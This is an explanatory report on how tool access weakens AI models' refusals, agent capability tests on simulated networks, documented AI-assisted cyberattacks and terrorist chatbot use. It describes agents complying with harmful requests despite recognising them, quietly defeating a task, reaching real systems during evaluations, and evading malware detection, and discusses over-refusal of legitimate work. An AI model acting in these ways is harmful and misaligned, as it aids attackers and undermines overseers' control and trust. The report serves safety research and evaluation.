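The larger change was in how the models used that information. As an invented example, suppose harm scores run from 0 to 10, and a model refuses requests that score above 2 in chat but only those above 6 when it has tools. It would refuse a request that scores 9 in both settings, but it would refuse one that scores 4 in chat and make a tool call for it as an agent. The measured pattern was similar. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points, and the difference generally shrank for the requests with the highest scores. If that holds elsewhere, tools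 weaken refusal most for requests that look only mildly harmful. Much of a conference fraud would probably fall in that range, because it consists largely of invitations, invoices and polite replies.

The harm signal does get somewhat weaker, however. In the Leuven experiments, a score built from chat requests ranked 95% of pairs correctly in chat and 81% with tools in Llama 3.1 8B. Pan and colleagues found a drop from 93% to 74% in the same model. The two teams emphasise different findings, but their figures are close. With tools, this model appears to have both a weaker harm signal and a higher threshold for refusing.

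Pan and colleagues then looked for the part of the agent's input that made the score less accurate. Adding a role description barely changed accuracy, and instructions for using tools lowered it a little. Tool descriptions had by far the largest effect in all three models tested. Developers normally write these descriptions in a structured format that software can read, with brackets, field names and data types. When the researchers rewrote them as plain text with the same meaning, accuracy for Llama recovered from 74% to 89%. When they kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, it recovered only to 78%.

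The format of the tool descriptions thus seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may come from training, where models see many examples of a structured description just before a tool call and may learn to treat the format itself as a cue to act. They did not test this idea, and the Leuven experiments cannot show which stage of training creates the difference.

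Evidence also suggests that a weakened signal is only part of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues measured a similar internal signal for refusal, which dropped with tools in four of their five models. When they reset it to its chat level during runs that had led to unsafe calls, this prevented only 13% to 34% of those calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma 3 27B, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools altogether. Refusal may depend on more than one internal signal.

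Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides another kind of evidence. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted the unsafe runs by keyword and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning acknowledged the risk in 222 of 254. This count is approximate because the keyword method is crude. In one example, the model identified the request as an attempt at manipulation, listed reasons not to comply, and then went ahead, arguing that the system's access controls would stop anything improper. The example fits the finding that a model can represent harm without refusing.

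### Safety prompts and tool descriptions

Models refuse more often when instructed to be careful and less often when instructed to act. In the study by Cartagena and Teixeira, a safety prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. A prompt that encouraged tool use lowered GPT-5.2's share to 16%. The same model could therefore look fairly safe or quite unsafe depending on a few sentences that most users never see.

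The effect of a safety prompt varies a great deal between models. Gupta and colleagues found that one cut the conditional rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, from 37% to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B, but hardly changed it in Mistral 7B. Pan and colleagues tried a safety prompt on AgentHarm's tasks and saw large gains in two small open-weight models but modest ones in two commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Flash's refusal rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 38.6% to 43.1%.

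A safety prompt protects against misuse only if the person who writes it wants the agent to refuse. A company that sells a finished product controls the system prompt and can include safety warnings, but a scammer who builds his own scaffold around a model writes his own prompt and will leave them out.

Pan and colleagues turned their finding about tool descriptions into a safeguard, which has the same limit. Before the agent acts, its model reads the request with plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether the request is safe to carry out. If the model judges it safe, the agent proceeds with the usual structured descriptions. Across four models, this check raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check that kept the structured descriptions raised it to only 45.0%.

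The safeguard also seems to have made the agents mishandle roughly nine more harmless tasks in every hundred. This estimate can be calculated from the published figures because the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, so overall accuracy is the average of the rates for the two halves. With the safeguard, overall accuracy was 79.6% and the agents refused 70.6% of harmful tasks, so they must have handled about 88.6% of harmless tasks correctly. The same calculation gives about 98% without the safeguard.

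GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful and harmless tasks when the check used structured descriptions than when it used plain text. It refused 66.4% of harmful tasks with the structured check and 57.4% with the plain-text one, which looks like an exception to the main finding. But by the same calculation, it handled only about 57% of harmless tasks correctly with the structured check, compared with 87% with the plain-text one, so both measures are needed to interpret the result.

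### How reliable the measurements are

Refusal rates are hard to compare across these studies, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it refused 93.9% of AgentHarm's tasks as an agent. Two years later, using tasks from the same collection, the Leuven team recorded 9.6% and Pan and colleagues 5.0%. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from the set-up. Part of the reason may be that the 2024 test required an unusual format for tool calls, because the model often made errors in the standard one. A refusal rate evidently depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and the size of the gap between chat and tools is much less certain than its direction.

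Chat tests and tool tests also measure refusal differently. In chat, another model usually reads the reply and decides whether it is a refusal, while with tools, software checks for particular calls. The fixed rules that Cartagena and Teixeira used for this wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs as forbidden, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. The wording of the requests can differ too. Gupta and colleagues' tool versions name specific tools and their chat versions don't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of mentioning them.

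A model can look less cautious because it uses tools more often. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs with a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time, while the other five models did so 21% to 33% of the time. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The comparison across all runs may still be the relevant one for a company choosing a model, since an agent that does nothing causes no harm, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model can tell a permitted action from a forbidden one.

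Most of the models in the paired experiments are small, and the researchers at Leuven switched off extended reasoning where they could. Leading agents normally reason before they act, which might make them more likely to refuse. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason before each action, its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 61.7%. However, the Claude example above shows that reasoning does not guarantee refusal.

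Finally, a model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily done any harm. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls that models wrote but never ran them, so their results can't show whether a longer project would have worked. In AgentHarm, GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task and then defeated its purpose without saying so, for instance by sending a respectful message when the user wanted an abusive one. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared research agents with the models inside them. Tested without an agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave a harmful answer to only 2.7%. About half of its replies were neither a recognisable refusal nor a harmful answer.

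### Leading models and over-refusal

The gap appears to be smaller in leading commercial models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares models that handle both images and text, with and without tools. On average, the commercial models failed to refuse 22.1% of harmful requests without tools and 26.3% with them. For open-weight models, the figures were 40.7% and 47.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most reliable model without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%, so about a third more harmful requests got through. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools, on every set of requests.

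It is harder to tell whether the newest models have closed the gap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at handling harmful requests in agentic settings, including requests for help with fraud or violent attacks. The overview gives no rates and doesn't compare the model's behaviour with and without tools, so GPT-6 Astra could be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent and still refuse less often than it does in chat.

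Anthropic tests chat and agentic misuse separately. In chat, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though less often when given the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website. Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Because the chat and agentic tests use different requests, the difference between their scores doesn't measure the gap between how a model behaves in chat and how it behaves when it can act.

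Developers can't simply train agents to refuse more, and the clearest example is cybersecurity. An intruder and the person protecting a network may both ask an agent to find its weaknesses, and the steps may be identical. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

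Refusing too many harmless requests can also weaken security if it drives defenders to models with weaker safeguards or leaves them without help that attackers have. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, so reducing over-refusal doesn't have to make a model less safe. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets an agent be more permissive with everyone else, but it depends on the company flagging the right users, and it may not yet have any reason to flag a scammer with a new account.

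## How far have agents carried harmful projects, in tests and in practice?

When a malicious request gets past a model's refusals, the harm depends on how much of the project the agent can finish. Testers give agents harmful projects in simulations and record how far they get. Developers, governments and security companies publish accounts of real misuse. Most of this evidence concerns cyberattacks. Agents have completed whole intrusions in tests and carried out most of the work in some real ones. Much less is known about fraud, online influence and biology.

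### How to test an agent

A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do rather than what it will agree to do, so testers often switch off its safeguards. They build an imitation of the systems the project would involve, give the agent a goal and tools, and leave it to work alone. For the fake conference, the imitation might include a web host, a bank and several hundred simulated customers. For an intrusion, testers use a cyber range, a complete network belonging to an invented company.

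Agents fail to finish most projects, so testers divide each project into steps that software can check. An agent that gets stuck at step 20 still receives credit for the first 19. Testers also set a limit, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They run each test several times because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. They also estimate how long a human expert would need for the same work.

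The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. It began by questioning models in chat. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, and later added cyber ranges. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, even expert-level puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps on many machines.

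The institute's results show how poorly puzzle scores predict success at a long intrusion. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles and completed a 32-step intrusion in three of ten attempts. With a 73% chance at each of 32 independent steps, it would have completed them all about once in 24,000 attempts. Most of the steps were presumably easier than an expert puzzle, and an agent can often retry a step that fails. A question-and-answer test is even less like the real task, because it can't show whether a model keeps track of what it has found, notices a failure or recovers from one.

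A larger token budget also improves results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its method, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This improvement took more money but no extra skill from the person running the agent. Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8.

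Estimates of how long the work would take a human are much rougher. The 32-step intrusion would take an expert 14 hours according to the paper, but 20 according to the institute's April results. Because the steps differ greatly in length, a step count can also make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%).

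Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. The institute reported this in August 2026 and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that it introduced before resuming most of its work. Testing agents without internet access may understate what they could do, because an attacker could give them that access.

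### The UK institute's simulated intrusions

The 32-step range, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network, from the first survey of its systems to complete control. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, averaging 22 steps over its ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it later that April, in two of ten attempts according to MindStudio's *Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Pass the 'Last Ones' Cyberattack Benchmark*. Ten runs are too few to rank the two models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

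The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but didn't extend this conclusion to well-defended systems. The Last Ones has no security staff and lacks some common defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

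The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weakness for models to find. The institute spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten the range the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6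 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent building the range. The five months aren't a human baseline, because building a network is a different task from breaking into it.

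The institute says the models did original research of a kind it had not seen in its ranges before, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. This counts against the sceptical argument that agents only automate what criminals can already buy, because nobody sells a ready-made way into a network whose weaknesses are unknown.

Zero Energy has automatic security controls but, unlike a real company, no people watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone undetected. Its network is also smaller than most corporate ones and has no real users. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. Both headline results are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do inside a network than of how it would get in. The next version of the range will test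 the two separately.

The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that completes a range may be capable of more. It ran both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI restricts high-risk cyber help in the public version, so an ordinary subscriber should not be able to repeat the test.

The security company Irregular found a similar jump when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On scenarios that require a complete attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the easiest of four levels and from 17% to 39% at the third. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

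### How much of each harm happens on a computer

Cyber intrusion suits agents best, because nearly all of the work is digital. Other harmful projects depend more on people or physical materials.

| Field | What an agent could do | What it can't do alone | How anyone would know it had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Almost everything from choosing a method to copying data | Turn stolen data into money or political advantage | The computer responds at once |
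| Fraud | Find victims, talk to them and keep records | Pass in-person checks and move money safely out of reach | A payment arrives, perhaps after weeks |
| Online influence | Write, post and run many accounts | Make real people pay attention or change their minds | Difficult to measure, even afterwards |
| Biology | Read, plan and analyse data | Obtain materials and do laboratory work | Physical results, often slow and ambiguous |

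The last column affects how quickly agents improve. METR found that agents improved fastest on work that software can check, and an intrusion allows such checks at almost every step. A fraudster's agent may wait days for a reply and never learn why someone stopped writing. An agent able to take over Zero Energy may therefore not be able to run a fake conference equally well.

Fraud involves a great deal of scripted conversation that agents could handle. Most of the staff in the operation that Gressel and colleagues described did this work. Developers have also seen their models misused for fraud. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), for example, includes a network of fake dating apps. However, such cases can't replace a test that follows a fraud from first message to final payment. The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues stopped at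 persuading volunteers to install a harmless app.

An agent can carry out every step of an online influence campaign, such as posting all day from a thousand accounts, and still change no opinions if nobody reads the posts. The same Anthropic report covers influence operations and lists state propaganda institutions among the actors the company caught. Counting their posts would show how much labour they saved, but the effect on readers would have to be measured separately.

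In biology, testers use knowledge tests and uplift studies based on harmless laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help a novice. That is much weaker than showing that an agent can complete a project, since none of the agents could do the physical work.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

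In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment for keeping it private. brainai-pro's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), a summary of a Verge story, reports that all 17 were targeted within a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious groups and government bodies, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

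The agent worked on the intrusions and helped decide what to take and how much to demand. The criminal chose to run an extortion scheme, set the agent's instructions and stood to collect the money. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic saw the case as an evolution in AI-assisted crime because the agent gave active help as well as advice. The number of victims who paid would measure the scheme's success better than the size of the demands, but Anthropic did not report it.

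A month later, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People selected the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from surveying a target to attacking it. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

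*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared this campaign with other misuse that Anthropic had found, using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The spies used 30 techniques. The median offender used 16, but several offenders whom Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. The spies stood out because they had built a scaffold that let the agent move from one stage to the next, deciding what to do and which data to collect. A safety test made up of separate questions about the 30 techniques would have missed this scaffold, which was the feature that most worried Anthropic.

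### The cases of 2026

In February 2026, researchers discovered that an attacker had broken into Mexican government bodies and water utilities with the help of AI models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, citing an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, write that the attacker paired OpenAI's GPT models with Anthropic's Claude. This means a person at least chose the models and combined them.

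When an attacker splits work between two developers' models, each developer can see only the requests sent to its own, so neither may see enough of the attack to recognise it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to do this more often.

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A Russian-speaking espionage group, for example, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. When a security product detected the group's software, agents kept revising it until the product no longer detected it. The human operator mostly refined the agents' instructions.

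Defenders have usually been able to slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, because attackers need time to replace them. If agents can replace them in hours, that delay shrinks. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory".

The same report describes several criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The intruder also collected credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. In another case, an intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A person still had to make the extortion demands credible and find a way to be paid.

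On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected signs of an attack that its spokesman called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The EU had never before reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, according to the Associated Press in Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). Payroll, leave requests and other staff services were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

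The attackers reportedly used a free scaffold for automated hacking that had been public since July and runs on commercial models. The FBI had warned a week earlier that criminals and states were using it, and that some intrusions went from target selection to privileged access in under three hours. So within a year of Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign, anyone could download much of what the spies had to build themselves.

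The NCSC's statements about cyberattacks changed within about two months. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, experts had still not observed one, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

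These statements are about slightly different things, since AI-assisted attacks could multiply from a low base without much effect on the total. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as finding that attackers exploited no novel weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Agents searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

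### How far to trust the reports

Much of what is known about the extortion and espionage cases comes from Anthropic, whose product the offenders used. The company benefits from looking vigilant, and reporting that spies rely on its agent also advertises the agent's capability. But admitting that its product helped to attack hospitals and governments is bad publicity, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The more serious problem is that Anthropic holds the records, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

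News coverage of the September cases, in CyberScoop and in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, described Anthropic's findings, so it isn't independent evidence. Better support comes from defenders and outside researchers. Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on one of the methods that the Russian group used. Outside researchers found the Mexican intrusions, and the NCSC and the European Commission drew on incidents in the organisations they protect. Together, these sources make it very likely that agents are doing substantial work in real attacks, but they don't confirm Anthropic's estimate of how much.

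The estimate of 80% to 90% is a share of actions, which can differ greatly from a share of working time. On the 32-step range, for example, 69% of the steps accounted for only 43% of the hours. An agent that sends thousands of automated requests will account for most of the actions, even if a person spent days deciding whom to attack. Applying the earlier calculation of saved labour to this estimate would assume that the two shares are the same. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the work succeeded.

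Agents also make mistakes that a criminal has to catch. In its espionage report, archived by the security blog mbgsec (2025), Anthropic describes the agent presenting public information as an important discovery. The spies had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

That obstacle may already be smaller. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to Curl, widely used software whose maintainers receive reports of possible security flaws. In 2025, AI-written reports of invented flaws flooded programmes that pay people to report flaws. By 2026, AI-written reports were still common, but Curl was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than it had before AI. Finding flaws is a different task from attacking a network, but an agent's false claims waste time in both.

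The published cases aren't typical either. Anthropic chose those in its September report because they were notable or new. The study by Guru and colleagues covers a wider group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these offenders were still using AI to prepare attacks instead of having it conduct them. About 69% used Claude to develop tools for an attack, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network after breaking in.

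The behaviour of these accounts was changing, though. Anthropic rated 33% of them as medium-risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The rating is also Anthropic's own, and adds up the threat an offender poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. It measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether the attack would succeed.

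About 80% of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code, but their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat interface. Having an agent available evidently didn't make someone more dangerous. Many Claude Code users may have asked for scripts they could have got in chat, while some chat users may have carried out the later steps themselves. The type of help mattered more, and the few who had the model work inside a victim's network scored about ten points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those who didn't.

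Anthropic also decides who belongs in the study. The blogger at mbgsec objects that the company seems to treat anyone who circumvents its content policy as a malicious actor. This is probably a minor problem for the 832 accounts, since Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail about malicious activity to classify. But careful offenders who reveal little about their aims are more likely to be missing as a result.

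Misuse of open-weight models leaves an even larger gap in the evidence. Someone who runs such a model on private computers sends no requests to its developer, so the developer can't detect the misuse or close an account. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that anyone can remove a released model's safeguards and that its developer can't recall it. The NCSC says attackers' costs have fallen largely because of hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Developers' reports would miss much of this activity, though victims and investigators can still see its effects.

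Developers could exaggerate misuse by choosing striking cases for their reports, and understate it by missing misuse outside their own systems. Nobody has the data to say which error is larger. A rise in reported incidents would also be hard to interpret, because developers, victims and governments have all begun to look for signs of AI.

### What the tests and the cases show together

In both test ranges and real attacks, agents can do most of the work between choosing a target and copying its data. Testers set the goal in the ranges, while in the documented attacks criminals or spies set it and then used whatever the agent brought back. There is no well-documented case of an agent running a criminal enterprise from choosing the victim to spending the money.

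Tests and real attacks also make up for some of each other's weaknesses as evidence. A test range has no staff who might notice an intruder. Real organisations at least sometimes do, and agents have broken into several of them, but mostly by exploiting familiar weaknesses, and investigators found many of the attacks easy to detect. Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness, but nobody was watching. Neither the tests nor the real attacks show an agent defeating a well-secured organisation whose security team is actively trying to stop it.

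Accidents during testing are a third kind of evidence. Martin reported in September 2026 that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These were failures of control rather than misuse, but they make it harder to argue that agents' skills work only in simulations.

The agents used in tests are probably some months ahead of those used in crimes. In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos or Fable models apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, so the other offenders had used weaker models. They also faced safeguards that the institute disables in its tests. Open-weight models could close the gap between tests and crimes. In July 2026, the institute estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed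 models in cyber skills, and it later found that this lag had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new ranges. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. Attackers could then have a model close to the version that beat Zero Energy, and no company would be able to restrict it. They would still need to get into the network, avoid its defenders and profit from what they took, and tests so far have barely measured those steps.

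## What is known about terrorists' use of chatbots?

The published evidence about terrorists mostly concerns people who asked a chatbot questions and then did everything else themselves, whereas agents have done most of the work in some recent cyberattacks. The evidence about terrorists includes interviews with former members of an armed group, criminal cases, and tests in which researchers posed as attackers. It leaves little doubt that terrorists use chatbots and that chatbots often answer them. It is much less clear whether the answers have made attacks more likely or more deadly.

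### Propaganda, radicalisation and operational advice

Propaganda is material that a group publishes to win support or spread fear, and a language model can help write, translate or illustrate it. Radicalisation is the process of coming to accept violence for a cause. A chatbot might contribute to it by agreeing with a user's grievances over many conversations. Operational advice is help with preparing, carrying out or concealing an attack. All three are content risks as long as a person takes every action outside the conversation.

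Propaganda is the easiest use to document because its makers want people to see it. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), an analysis by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, cites research that found wide use of AI-generated material among jihadists and among far-right accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society. Requests for operational advice are private, and often only the user and the chatbot company have a record of them. Estimates based on what researchers can find online will therefore tend to exaggerate propaganda's share of terrorists' AI use.

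### Boko Haram's AI units

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. The study, which the programme published in July 2026, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews. According to ADF Magazine, some of the interviewees had been mid-level commanders or had done technical work, and their involvement ended in 2024.

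Sources differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, but Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, gives summer 2025 and early 2026. Her own dates are presumably right. If so, members who left in 2024 were recalling events from at least six months earlier, and in some cases well over a year earlier.

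Interviewees said both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The units questioned chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other users. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts abroad. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions and received answers through the chain of command. Interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools.

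Foreign jihadists had introduced many of the users to AI. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them attended by about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Former members of the rival faction reported training through different contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI now spreads between armed groups by the same routes that weapons skills and battlefield tactics long have.

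Boko Haram factions used chatbots to solve technical problems, plan, handle security and review what had gone wrong after an operation. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich describes AI as an "operational assistant" for everyday questions. Some interviewees were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the group's use of AI remained conventional.

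These accounts describe people using chatbots rather than agents. They asked a question, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Small Wars Journal concludes that AI is "automating operational planning" and decision-making in terrorist groups, which is a stronger claim than the interviews support. If anything, the AI units did by hand some of what an agent's scaffold does in software. They took a problem from one part of the organisation, put it to a model and carried the result to someone who could act on it.

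### What former members can and cannot establish

The interviews are stronger evidence of how the factions organised their use of AI than of what they gained from it. A former commander is likely to remember who held the laptop, who taught the course and whether he was allowed to ask a question himself. The factions are rivals and learned from different people, so the similarity of their accounts makes it less likely that the accounts were entirely made up. A commander would find it much harder to judge how an operation would have gone without a chatbot.

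Interviewees did report gains, including more effective weapons and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. If the networks that brought AI training also brought weapons skills and tactical experience, a faction could have improved because of that other help and credited the software. Interviewees may also remember helpful answers better than wrong or useless ones.

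A stronger study would compare similar units with and without access to AI, which is hardly possible in a war, or check the interviews against chat records, which would require help from AI companies. The study also does not compare chatbots with web search, and any advantage might vary by place. A fighter in a remote camp with no specialist to ask could gain more from a chatbot than somebody in a city with good internet access and time to read.

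Former members said that chatbots sometimes refused sensitive requests, but that users with extensive training could often get round the refusals. The safeguards therefore failed to stop the group but probably limited who could use the tools effectively. ICCT takes the study to show that terrorist groups can easily bypass all of the chatbots' guardrails, but these accounts are more mixed. They also concern earlier models, and Juelich did not test whether the same users would succeed against the safeguards of the latest ones.

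### Plots in Europe and North America

A person planning an attack alone can consult a chatbot on a phone, even without access to an AI unit. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova found at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the beginning of 2025 and October 2026, or about one every two months. They analyzed twelve violent plots in which the plotters got some help from chatbots. They focused on operational use and excluded propaganda.

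In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning an attack, and they allege that the suspect used AI to do so. Most details are still confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot supplied something important or answered a question that any search engine could have handled. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), authorities say that gunmen who were not stopped in time used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

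*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, gives a higher count than ICCT's. It reports more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because the nonprofit's tracker includes mass violence without a terrorist motive and isn't limited to two continents. A death can count as "linked" whether the killer relied on a chatbot for months or asked it a single question and would have acted anyway.

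The number of known cases seems to be rising. Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. Part of the increase may reflect the spread of chatbots. As people turn to them instead of search engines, plotters will too, and police will learn to look for chat histories on the devices they seize. A list of AI-assisted plots can't show whether chatbots increase the number of plots. Researchers would also need to know how many plots there were in total and how many people with similar intentions never used AI.

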